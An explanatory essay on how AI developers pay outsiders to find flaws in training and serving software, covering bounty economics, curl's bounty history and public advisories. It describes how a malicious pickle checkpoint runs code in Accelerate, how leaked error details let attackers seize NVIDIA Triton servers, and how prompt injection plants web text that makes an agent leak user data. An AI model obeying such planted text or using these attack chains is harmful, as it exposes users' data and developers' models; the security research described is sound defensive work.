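# Paying people to find flaws in AI infrastructure: bounties, audits, red teams and internal review

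## AI infrastructure, its flaws and the ways to pay for finding them

AI infrastructure is the software and systems that developers use to train, test, store and serve AI models. Most of it is ordinary software that moves files, divides work among machines, keeps logs and answers requests over a network, and it has the usual flaws. Some would let an outsider copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or read what its users type. Others could corrupt what the model learns. Developers therefore pay people to find flaws before an attacker does, through a reward for each confirmed report, a fixed fee to a firm, a contest prize or a salary.

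Much of this software is new. For *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 reusable AI infrastructure projects from GitHub, a public host of source code. Of these, 262 dated from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026. AI companies also have private code, which outsiders cannot count.

### One model, from data to use

The development of Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easy to follow because the institute published almost everything that went into the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) names the software used at most stages.

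Building a language model starts with a data pipeline, the programs that turn collected text into training material. Olmo's makers started with about 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text and trained on up to 5.9 trillion of them. One program processed the data, another removed duplicates, and a third held the recipes for mixing sources. Anyone who could alter these programs, or the files they write, could alter the model's training data.

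The next layer is the training cluster. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, under a training program called OLMo-core. Other developers build this layer from different software. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer open model, lists Primus and Megatron-LM for training, Ray for coordinating machines and SGLang for generating text. Several of those programs come from other organisations, so a developer inherits flaws in code it did not write.

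An experiment tracker records the settings and measurements of each training run. Olmo's training logs are public, which is unusual. Trackers can be worth attacking. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists them among the services that hold data and credentials (the passwords and access keys that open other systems).

Late in training, Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, a program (the reward and grading code) marks the answer, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn higher marks. For mathematics, Olmo's grader compares the answer with a reference solution. For programming, it runs the model's code against tests. For open-ended chat, a second language model gives a score between 0 and 1. A mistake in any of these graders could teach the model the wrong lesson, even without an intruder. The programming grader also has to run code that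 no person has read. Olmo's team ran it on a rented cloud service, away from the training machines, but they give speed and capacity as their reasons, not security.

All this produces a model file, or checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. The Allen Institute gives its checkpoints away, but at a company that sells access to a private model, the checkpoint is what a thief would most want.

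An inference server loads the checkpoint and answers requests. Olmo's team used one called vLLM well before the model had any public users, because reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of new answers to grade. For the larger model, they used 20 machines, each with several GPUs, to generate answers and only 8 for training. In Instella-MoE's training, the updated weights go to the serving engines after every step. Because serving software is also part of training, a flaw in it could expose a model that its developer has not yet released.

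The last kind of infrastructure is agent tools, the software that lets a model act. The team trained one version of Olmo 3 for function calling, in which the model writes a request, such as a search, and a surrounding program carries it out. Agent tools are now the most crowded part of the field. Of the 688 projects that Dong and colleagues collected, 373 exist mainly to coordinate agents.

### Two flaws from the public record

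Accelerate is a Hugging Face library that developers use to train and run models. In December 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, the security firm Trend Micro's flaw-finding programme, published a warning about it, *(0Day) Hugging Face Accelerate Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Deserialization means turning a saved file back into objects in memory, and Accelerate did this to checkpoints without properly checking their contents. If an attacker persuaded someone to open a malicious checkpoint, the attacker's code would run with the same access as the victim's program.

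In its account of a similar flaw in NVIDIA's Merlin software, the Zero Day Initiative explains how a file of numbers can run commands. Pickle, a common Python format for saved objects, can carry instructions as well as data, and a program that opens a pickle file follows those instructions as it reads. In Merlin, the attacker's command ran before any weights had loaded, and an attacker could then reach training data and model weights.

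*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) counted 85 cases of unsafe file loading among the security issues that developers reported in AI projects. The problem recurs across projects. NVD's *CVE-2025-53002 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records a flaw of this type in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting language models, and Dong and colleagues later found a similar flaw in ms-swift, a separate tool. A search for copied code would have missed the ms-swift flaw because the two programs load files in different ways.

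The serving example is NVIDIA's Triton, a popular open-source inference server. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the security company Wiz in August 2025, describes a chain of weaknesses that looked minor one by one. A very large request caused an error, and the error message revealed the name of a private area of the server's memory. Triton also had a legitimate feature that let customers name a memory area for the server to use, but it did not check whether that area belonged to the customer. An attacker without an account could combine the two to read and write the server's private memory, and Wiz concluded that this could lead to complete control of the machine. With that control, the attacker could have stolen the models, read users' data, changed the answers users received or moved on to other systems in the same organisation.

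A vLLM flaw that the NVD catalogued in 2026 starts in much the same way. An invalid image produced an error message that revealed a memory address, which cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. Combined with a bug in the image-decoding software, the flaw could let the attacker run code on the server.

All of these are accounts of what an attacker could have done. Neither Wiz nor the Zero Day Initiative reported a victim.

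### Security flaws and safety flaws

The Accelerate and Triton cases are security flaws, which let someone read, change or stop things without authorisation. A safety flaw makes an AI system more likely to cause harm, whether or not anyone breaks in. For example, a customer with a valid account might word a request in a way that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, even though the customer has accessed nothing without permission and every server has worked as designed. OpenAI (2026) has run private reward campaigns on biological risks in its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

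Some cases, such as prompt injection, fall in between. The attacker plants text where someone else's AI agent will read it, such as on a web page, and the agent follows the planted instructions. If the agent then leaks its user's private data, the result looks like a break-in, though the attacker never broke into a server. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) sets out two views of such cases. On one view, AI flaws are special because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data rather than rules a programmer wrote. On the other, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the target is a database or a language model.

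The outcome view handles leaks well but is less useful for the weapons example, where no data leaks and no permission fails. That seems reason enough to keep safety flaws as a separate category. OpenAI did this in March 2026, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and transfer them between the two when necessary. The safety programme covers prompt injection, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Conventional security reports rarely need such a rule, because a check missing from a server is usually missing on every request.

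### What happens to a report

A hunter is an outside researcher who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. A hunter's report first goes to triage, where a reviewer checks whether it is true, new, in scope and serious. A proof of concept, a working demonstration that the flaw is real, helps with the first check. The valid share is the fraction of submitted reports that triage confirms. For example, Dong and colleagues' automated search tool reported 31 candidate flaws in one test, of which 24 were real. If a programme received the same 31 as reports, its valid share would be 77%.

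Severity measures how much damage a flaw could do and how easily. The most common scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The Zero Day Initiative gave the Accelerate flaw 7.8. The attack is simple, needs no account on the victim's machine and can do serious damage, but the victim has to open a file, which lowers the score. Scores also depend on who assigns them. Red Hat, which lists four of its own AI products as affected by the Accelerate flaw, warns that its ratings can differ from other organizations' because each vendor builds the software differently.

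Scope is the list of systems and kinds of flaw that a programme will pay for. A severe flaw can still fall outside it, as happened with the Accelerate report. The Zero Day Initiative sent the report to a third-party bounty programme on 3 September 2025, and eight days later the programme rejected it as out of scope. The finders, who wanted no reward, asked when a fix would come and then wrote directly to Hugging Face's security team. In October the company replied that it would change nothing. The advisory gives no reason for the refusal. A vendor can reasonably hold that nobody should load a checkpoint from a stranger, and Red Hat gives its customers similar advice, which is to avoid untrusted checkpoint files.

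Both finders followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and withholds the details until a fix is ready or the finder decides that the vendor has had long enough. Wiz reported the Triton chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. On 4 August, NVIDIA released the patches and Wiz published its account, but withheld the final steps of the attack. The Zero Day Initiative waited 106 days, gave Hugging Face six days' notice and published without a fix, which is what "0Day" in its title means. Coordinated disclosure also requires a way to reach the vendor, and Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 AI product companies they checked.

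### Five ways to pay

Piao and colleagues call a published policy a bug bounty if it offers money for reports, and a vulnerability disclosure programme if it only sets out the scope and rules for reporting. People who look for flaws can also be paid in other ways. The table gives the usual terms of each, though individual contracts vary. Red teams and contests are on separate lines because their payment terms differ.

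| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who bears the loss if nothing turns up | Who sees the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty open to the public | A reviewer confirms a report; severity usually sets the amount | The hunter, in unpaid time | No outsider, unless the code is already public |
| Payment per validated report to invited hunters | A reviewer confirms a report | The hunter, unless the developer adds a fee for taking part | The invited hunters, if the developer shares it |
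| Fixed-budget audit | The firm completes the agreed work | The developer | The audit firm, as a rule |
| Red team | The team carries out the agreed attack exercise | The developer | Often nobody on the team, since it works as an outside attacker would |
| Prize contest | Rank, first success or a share of a common pot | Entrants who win nothing, and the organiser too if it has guaranteed the pot | Entrants, if the organiser provides it |
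| Internal review | Salary | The developer | The reviewer |

The first two rows, payment per validated report and bug bounties, are easy to confuse. Payment per validated report is a rule that only confirmed reports are paid for. A bug bounty is a standing programme that uses this rule, along with a published scope, a scale of rewards and people to triage reports. The programme may be public or by invitation, and the organisation that runs it need not own the software. Huntr, for example, pays for flaws in other people's open-source AI code, as Ayala and Garcia describe in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*.

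A developer can also apply the rule without a standing programme. It could invite ten specialists, show them a private training system for a month and pay only for the flaws its reviewers confirm. OpenAI rewarded 409 flaws through its public security bounty between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also runs private campaigns, which researchers have to apply to join.

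The last column of the table matters to AI developers. Accelerate and Triton are both open source, so the people who found their flaws could study the code without permission. Flaws in open code are also the most likely to reach a public advisory, so the public record contains little about the private data pipelines, trackers and graders inside AI companies. An ordinary bounty doesn't let hunters see that private code, so only the developer's employees can look for flaws in it unless the developer chooses to show it to someone else.

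## How payment per validated report directs a hunter's effort

A hunter who earns money only from confirmed reports has to choose where to look before knowing whether there is anything to find. The choice turns on a simple estimate:

expected gain = p(1 − d)vR − c

Here p is the chance that the search finds a flaw, d is the chance that someone else has already reported it, and v is the chance that the programme accepts the report. Programmes usually pay nothing for duplicates. The reward is R, and c is the cost of the search, including the hunter's time.

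Suppose p is 5%, d is 30%, v is 60%, the reward is $5,000 and the search costs $100. The chance that a search ends in a payment is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.021, or about one in 48. The hunter therefore earns an average of $105 per search, or $5 after costs. If the programme triples the reward to $15,000, average earnings rise to $315 and profit rises to $215, which is 43 times as much, because the search still costs $100.

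Even when searches are profitable on average, a hunter can lose money in a given month. A hunter who spends $4,800 on 48 such searches still has a 36% chance of earning nothing. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, surveyed hunters in two rounds, of 56 and 159 people, and interviewed 24. Nine interviewees mentioned uncertainty about payment, and four kept a full-time job elsewhere for a steady income.

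Because p, 1 − d, v and R are multiplied together, a programme can increase the hunter's gain without raising the reward. Raising v from 60% to 90%, perhaps by writing a clearer scope, has the same effect as raising the reward by 50%, and increases the gain from $5 to $57.50. Fixing flaws quickly lowers d, because other hunters can still find and report a flaw, for no reward, until it is fixed. In a survey by Akgul and colleagues, hunters ranked slow or missing replies as their biggest problem, followed by decisions they disagreed with and unclear scope.

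Cheaper searching helps too. Halving c in the example raises the gain to $55. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the trade in unpatched flaws that the company, which hosts bounty programmes for other firms, worked on with researchers from MIT and Harvard. They concluded that price alone does not control that market, and that incentives for flaw-finding tools are a more efficient way to use up attackers' stock of secret flaws.

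### Cheap searches first

Two targets with the same reward can be worth very different amounts to a hunter. For example, a hunter can test an experiment tracker's web page from a laptop and send a proof of concept that a reviewer can repeat in minutes. But a flaw in the program that divides a training run among machines might appear only when several machines with GPUs run together, and the hunter would have to rent them. If renting them raised c from $100 to $1,000 and changed nothing else, the reward would have to exceed about $47,600 for the search to be profitable.

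Reports of flaws that slowly corrupt what a model learns are also more expensive to prepare and more likely to fail validation, because the hunter may need a long training run to demonstrate the flaw and the reviewer may need another to confirm it. All this is a prediction from the formula, and studies of hunters' behaviour have so far dealt mostly with websites and ordinary software.

Hunters' accounts of their choices fit the prediction, though. Akgul and colleagues asked hunters to rate the factors that decide which programme they work on, and they rated scope highest, above the reward. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a large scope, mainly because it gives them more places to look. Familiar technology rated almost as high as the reward, and most interviewees said it made flaws easier to find. One sought out programmes that pay nothing, because flaws are easy to find there.

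A hunter who knows web software therefore has good reason to stay with it. Hunters do learn new skills when there is demand. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* found that 58% of the researchers it surveyed had trained in AI or machine learning security and 41% were already testing AI systems. But these figures come from a vendor and cover AI in general, and an outsider can reach a chatbot much more easily than the cluster that trained it.

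### Why hunters leave for new programmes

The value of p falls as hunters find the easy flaws. At a $5,000 reward, the hunter in the example breaks even when p is just under 4.8%. If p drops to 4%, the hunter loses an average of $16 per search and should leave, even if many flaws remain. A new programme with the same reward and a p of 15% would bring an average gain of $215 per search. Moving there is as good for the hunter as the old programme tripling its reward.

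Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, looked for this pattern in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, with data up to February 2016. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, after which the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme that received 100 reports in its first week would receive about 40 in its tenth week and 21 in its fifty-second. Among the exceptions, Twitter received reports at a nearly constant rate, and reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

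They then looked at the programmes from the hunter's side. Let k be the number of flaws that one hunter finds in one programme. The hunter's total reward grows as k^1.40, but the chance of finding that many flaws shrinks as k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as k^−0.45 and at ten flaws is about 35% of the payoff at one. If k instead counts a hunter's finds across all programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19. On these figures, a hunter does better by finding a few flaws in each of many programmes than by searching for many in one.

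Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences between people. Each hunter finds the flaws that their skills and habits allow, then gets stuck, while a newcomer with different ones may still do well on the same software. The researchers' calculation leaves out c, the cost of a search to the hunter, because they had no data on it. So they cannot tell a programme that is running out of flaws from one where the remaining flaws are no longer worth the effort of finding. A developer whose bounty programme receives few reports may simply be paying too little for the flaws that remain.

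Later data from HackerOne also show a decline. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used records from August 2014 to January 2020 that included private programmes. They found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, other things equal. That is a large difference, since the median programme received four.

New code raises p again, at least for a while. Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to point hunters to major updates, raise rewards temporarily, and put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping successful ones. This advice seems well suited to AI infrastructure, where much of the software is new and changes often.

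### How much the price matters

Sridhar and Ng found that higher rewards bring only slightly more valid reports, far fewer than they would if hunters strictly followed the formula. They put the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in reports for each 1% change in the reward, between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. A 10% rise in rewards would thus bring 1% to 2% more valid reports. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in telling small companies that modest rewards are enough, but what hunters want could plausibly explain the result.

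Money ranked first among the benefits that Akgul and colleagues asked hunters about, slightly ahead of learning. They converted the ratings into scores, where the chance that a hunter prefers a benefit with score a to one with score b is a/(a + b). Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would prefer money to learning only 53% of the time. Enjoyment came third with 0.140. Reputation, which earlier researchers had thought might matter as much as money, scored 0.048, and merchandise came last.

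Hunters can learn from the search and enjoy it whether or not anyone accepts the report. If the learning and enjoyment are worth $150 to the hunter in the example, the gain is $155 at the old reward and $365 after the reward triples. That is about a 2.4-fold increase, compared with 43-fold when only money counts. More than half of the 159 hunters also worked on bounties part-time, for ten hours a week or less.

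The formula also omits the benefit of protection from lawsuits. A reward in the ordinary range is unlikely to make up for a court case, and six interviewees would not consider a programme without a legal safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to sue hunters who keep to the rules.

Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that their elasticity estimate counts trivial and critical reports the same, because their data did not record how severe each flaw was. They think the true elasticity is probably higher. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care little about price, while the best hunters, who have other offers, care a good deal.

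### Google's reward rise of July 2024

Google provided a better test when it raised its top reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on its servers, from $31,337 to $101,010. The reward for the same kind of flaw in its lowest-priority applications stayed at $1,337 to $5,000. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with July to December 2024. Their data cover 957 distinct flaws from 487 researchers, in Google's web applications and cloud services.

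The total rose 37%, from 35.4 flaws a month to 48.3. Flaws in Tier 0, the systems where a flaw could have global impact, rose much more steeply, from 0.33 a month to 3.33, or from about six in the earlier 18 months to 20 in the later six. The share of flaws in Tier 2, Google's ordinary applications, fell by about half. Hunters seem to have shifted their effort from systems with mid-range rewards to those with the highest.

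Wang and colleagues calculated elasticities for several groups of flaws. Google's reviewers mark exceptional reports as "high merit", and "high severity" here includes critical flaws. Wang and colleagues later revised the paper, and two of the estimates changed.

| Flaws counted | Extra flaws a month | Elasticity in the first version (95% interval) | Elasticity in the revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
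| All | 12.9 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | 0.21 |
| Tier 0 | 3.0 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | 7.24 |
| High merit | 4.2 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) | 1.34 |
| High severity | 5.6 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) | 0.24 |

The figure for all flaws is close to Sridhar and Ng's, which suggests that the low elasticity on HackerOne was not due to chance. The Tier 0 figure is large but should be read cautiously. It is based on about two dozen flaws, so its interval is very wide, and almost any increase looks large against a starting rate of one flaw every three months. The number of high-severity flaws rose more than the number of Tier 0 flaws, but their elasticity is tiny because they already made up about 28% of all flaws before the change. The interval for high merit runs from below 1 to 9, which is too wide to tell whether reports grew faster or slower than rewards.

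Wang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the higher price caused the increases. First, they looked at two other Google programmes, for abuse and for open-source software, whose price lists had stayed much the same since 2022. Those programmes received reports of 367 flaws from 199 researchers, and their monthly count rose only from 14.9 to 16.5. Second, they fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and checked whether the count jumped where the lines met. The Tier 0 count did jump, and the revised version of the paper estimates that a jump that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.028). For the total count the figure was 27%, too high to rule out chance. The first version had reported lower p-values, 0.005 for Tier 0 and 0.095 for the total.

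A delay could hide a real effect on the total, since a flaw can take months to find and the data end after six months. The bigger problem is Google Cloud, which accounted for about 40% of the flaws before it got its own bounty programme in October 2024. Without the Cloud flaws, the total no longer rises, so publicity for the new programme may have caused some of the increase. Tier 0 and high-merit flaws still increase without Cloud. Excluding Cloud is an imperfect check, though, because in December a large Google grant drew some of the best hunters away from the remaining programme.

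The extra reports were expensive. Google's average reward per flaw rose from $1,507 to $4,175. At the observed reporting rates, its monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. Some of the extra money paid for more valuable flaws rather than a larger number of them, but much of it must have gone to hunters who would have reported their finds for the old reward.

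These results come from people working mostly without AI help. Wang and colleagues stopped at the end of 2024 partly because AI tools changed bug hunting so much in 2025. Such tools lower c for everyone, so the same price rise today might well have a different effect.

### Flat and tiered prices

A flat price pays the same for any valid flaw. It is easy to understand and leaves little to argue about, but it steers hunters to whatever is easiest to find. A severe flaw that is hard to reach might have a p of 1% and a search cost of $300. Few people look for it, so d is 10%, and a severe flaw is hard to dismiss, so v is 80%. At a flat $5,000, the search loses $264 on average, and the hunter in the earlier example would rather keep looking for minor flaws. A tiered price list that paid $50,000 for severe flaws and $1,000 for minor ones would reverse the choice, because the hard search would gain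 $60 on average and the easy one would lose $79.

Most large programmes pay in tiers. Google's list sets rewards by the kind of access an attacker would gain and the importance of the system. Before July 2024, some rewards were the same regardless of the system's importance. A flaw that let an attacker run code on a server earned $31,337 whether it was in an ordinary application or in one that could expose users' accounts. The new list paid $75,000 for the first and $101,010 for the second.

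Hunters read such lists selectively. Of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, three specialised in severe flaws and cared mainly about the top rewards. Three others looked at the prices for low and medium flaws because they did not expect to find a critical one. Raising only the top prices may therefore have little effect on many of a developer's hunters, which could be one reason Google's total responded so weakly.

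The drawback of tiers is that they make R uncertain. A hunter may report what looks like a $50,000 flaw and receive $5,000 after the reviewer lowers the severity. Most of the interviewees had at some point disagreed with a programme's verdict on a report, and seven would have liked to be paid for their effort. According to Sridhar and Ng, Google partly does this by giving established hunters a retainer with bonuses for results. A retainer shifts part of c to the developer, so it can justify a search that the formula would otherwise rule out.

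Rewards could also rise over time. Maillart and colleagues describe Ozment's proposal for a reward that starts low and grows steadily until someone reports a flaw. The growth is meant to compensate for the increasing difficulty of finding each new flaw, and the fear that another hunter will report first discourages waiting. But a hunter who feels safe from competition has a reason to delay reporting a known flaw while the reward grows, which would leave software already in use exposed for longer.

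### Open and invited programmes

For the individual hunter, an invitation to a private programme mostly means less competition. If d falls from 30% to 10% in the original example, the gain rises from $5 to $35. In Akgul and colleagues' study, nine interviewees said that private programmes have fewer hunters, but three found them just as crowded. Overall preferences were almost evenly split, with 11 interviewees preferring private programmes and nine preferring public ones.

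For the developer, the main attraction of an open programme is variety. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many flaws. This may be partly because programmes with plenty of easy flaws attract more hunters.

Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, which someone has to check. In their regression, with other factors held constant, public programmes receive only about one more valid report a month than private ones, and that estimate is shaky.

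An invitation can also change p and c, and for AI infrastructure this may matter more than the number of competitors. A developer that lends invited hunters a small test cluster saves them the cost of renting one, and a developer that shows them its private training code makes flaws easier to find. Few developers would offer either to the public. However, an invited group is smaller and less varied. Beginners have particular trouble getting in, because developers tend to invite hunters with a reputation, and building one requires accepted reports.

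### Do higher rewards only move hunters between firms?

Skilled hunters are scarce. According to Sridhar and Ng, the top 7% of hunters account for nearly 40% of valid reports on HackerOne. If one company raises its rewards and these hunters switch to its program, its software gets safer while someone else's goes unsearched, and the public may gain nothing.

There is some evidence of this. Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, although the team had expected them to lose the most. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of new programmes and objected that Maillart's team might have cause and effect reversed, since companies may launch programmes when they see others receiving many reports. That is a fair concern about the method,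 but it cannot explain the result, because this pattern would link new programmes to more reports for existing ones, and Maillart's team found fewer.

The later study doesn't establish whether new programmes reduce reports to existing ones either. Its estimates are still slightly negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A separate version of the study in Stanford's repository, also called *Hacking for Good*, came to the opposite conclusion, that new programmes do reduce those reports. Because the two versions disagree, the study is weak evidence for either side.

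Google's reward increase is more relevant because it concerns rewards rather than launches. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, no other large programme raised its rewards in the same period. The number of new researchers did not grow noticeably, but a few very productive ones joined, and they may well have come from other companies' programmes. Hardly any came from Google's other programmes. Researchers who already knew Google's programme found many of the additional high-value flaws, which looks more like a switch to different targets than a move from another company's programme. But these researchers may also have spent less time on other companies' programmes, which nobody has measured.

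The objection also assumes that when a hunter moves, one firm gains exactly what the other loses. Maillart's results give reason to doubt this. A hunter who has stopped finding flaws in one programme may find several in the next, so the first firm loses less than the second gains. This works best when skills carry over easily, as they do between websites. Probably far fewer people can find flaws in a distributed training system, so a higher reward at one AI developer is more likely to harm another.

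## Checking reports and the cost of false ones

Someone has to read every report to find out whether it is true, and the hunter does not pay for the reader's time. A false report can take a few minutes to write and several hours to check.

The fullest public record of this problem comes from curl, an open-source program and code library for moving data over networks. It has perhaps 30 billion installations and is ordinary software rather than AI infrastructure. Its maintainers publish reports after closing them, including the wrong ones. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and current leader, has written about each change in how the project handles reports.

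### Who pays for triage

The hunter searches for flaws and writes the report, and the recipient does nearly all the work after that. At curl, Stenberg verifies the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code and drafts a public advisory, while keeping the hunter and the rest of the security team informed. A false report needs only the first of these steps, but they can be slow. In a July 2025 post, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, some of it by people who do not work on curl full-time.

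Convincing false reports take the longest to check. In December 2023 a bug hunter reported a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw. He then questioned the sender for part of the day, got answers that looked like a language model's, and closed the report. The WebSocket code was experimental and outside the bounty's scope, so even a correct report would not have earned a bounty.

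The rewards were less of a burden for curl. For most of the programme's life, they were paid by the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from large companies. HackerOne hosted the programme for free, but neither organisation paid for the maintainers' time.

A host such as HackerOne could filter reports before they reach the customer. Customers want fewer false reports, but the host also needs plenty of active hunters, and any filter turns some of them away. When a false report gets through, the customer's staff lose hours checking it.

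### The break-even rule

Let q be the valid share, V the value of a valid report after paying its reward, and C the cost of checking one report. Out of n reports, qn are valid and bring in qnV, but the programme has to check all n, at a cost of nC. The average gain per report is therefore qV − C, and the programme gains only if

qV > C, or q > C/V

If V is $4,000 and C is $300 (four hours of a reviewer's time at $75 an hour), the threshold is 7.5%.

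| Valid share | Reports checked per valid flaw | Checking cost per valid flaw | Gain per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | $2,000 | $300 |
| 7.5% | 13.3 | $4,000 | $0 |
| 5% | 20 | $6,000 | −$100 |

A programme can cross the threshold from gain to loss even if the number of valid reports stays the same. If it receives 100 reports and 15 are valid, it gains $30,000. If another 200 reports arrive and all are false, the 15 valid reports make up only 5% of the total, and the programme loses $30,000 overall.

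A higher reward raises the threshold because it reduces V. Adding $1,000 to the reward in this example cuts V to $3,000 and raises the threshold to 10%. If the higher reward also attracts more false reports, q falls as the threshold rises.

V varies much more between programmes than C does. If a developer's average valid report is worth $40,000, perhaps because the programme covers only the servers that hold model weights, the developer would break even when 0.75% of reports are valid. False reports are therefore a stronger argument against paying for minor flaws than against paying for severe ones.

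### How curl's bounty ended

curl opened its bounty in April 2019. By the end of 2023 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 were security flaws and 77 were ordinary bugs or similar. The other 66% were neither, but at that time Stenberg found most of the rubbish quick to spot and discard.

He dates the decline to the second half of 2024. By his account, more than 15% of reports in earlier years turned out to be real flaws, though one of his older posts gives 17 out of 129, or 13%, for a two-year period. The share fell below 5% in 2025. With the illustrative values above, that drop turns a gain of $300 per report into a loss of at least $100.

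Stenberg partly blamed "AI slop", meaning reports that a language model had largely made up. Reports that seemed to be written by people had also got worse, and he suspected that AI had misled their senders. Some hunters argued at length that a trivial finding was critical and showed no interest in helping to fix it. He also wondered whether hunters had already found the easy flaws after five years of rewards, as the falling discovery rates in other programmes would suggest.

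The programme closed on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In the 16 January issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the main aim of closing it was to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports. He hoped people would still report real flaws.

There was already reason to doubt that the bounty alone explained curl's rise in reports. HackerOne told curl that report volumes at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still thought the reward explained much of the increase, but he admitted he did not know why curl suffered more than the others.

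### What happened without the money

When curl dropped its rewards, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Volume fell, and Stenberg counted only eight reports in the month on GitHub, one of them a real flaw (*Daniel's week* for February 27, 2026). The drop might have come from the end of rewards, the unfamiliar channel or both. Some AI slop still reached the new inbox, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for February 12 (2026).

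GitHub's reporting tools disappointed the curl team, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again*. New reports came in at once. Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* for March 13 (2026) that no reporter had mentioned the lack of a reward.

| Period | Reward | Channel | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
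| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About one every two days | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | 8 in the month | 1 of 8 |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| Late May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than one a day | Not stated |

Ending the rewards thus brought no lasting fall in the volume of reports, though it may have reduced the junk. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for March 20 (2026) describes obvious slop as less frequent than before the bounty closed. But AI tools were improving in the same months. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the recovery to 15% or 16% and adds that maintainers of more than 20 other projects had seen the same trend. Stenberg's poll was informal, but it suggests that better tools did more for quality than curl's change of policy.

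Twice as many reports with three times the valid share means about six times as many real flaws. By the break-even rule, curl should have been benefiting, yet its maintainers were close to exhaustion. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes how his complaints shifted from "stupid LLMs" to the new surplus of good reports. The rule includes the benefit to everyone who uses curl, but only a handful of people do the work. V had also become small for many of the reports, because every flaw of the previous few years had been of low or medium severity.

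Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users, but conceded that it was too early to be sure. Whether such a pause does harm depends partly on when serious flaws are found. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw in nearly three years, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. If she had found it at the start of July, she would have had to wait a month to report it.

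### Google's pause

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Google cited "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Reports sent before that date still count, and Google's cloud programme may take some new ones. The company promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

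That same month, Stenberg told his readers that slop had practically disappeared. One explanation for the difference is that Google still offered money and curl did not. But the two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since only 15% of curl's reports are valid security reports. Stenberg is more generous about the rest because about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which he is glad to fix. A programme that pays only for security flaws might classify all of those as "not valid". Google gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its rejected reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

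### Which uses of AI go with valid reports

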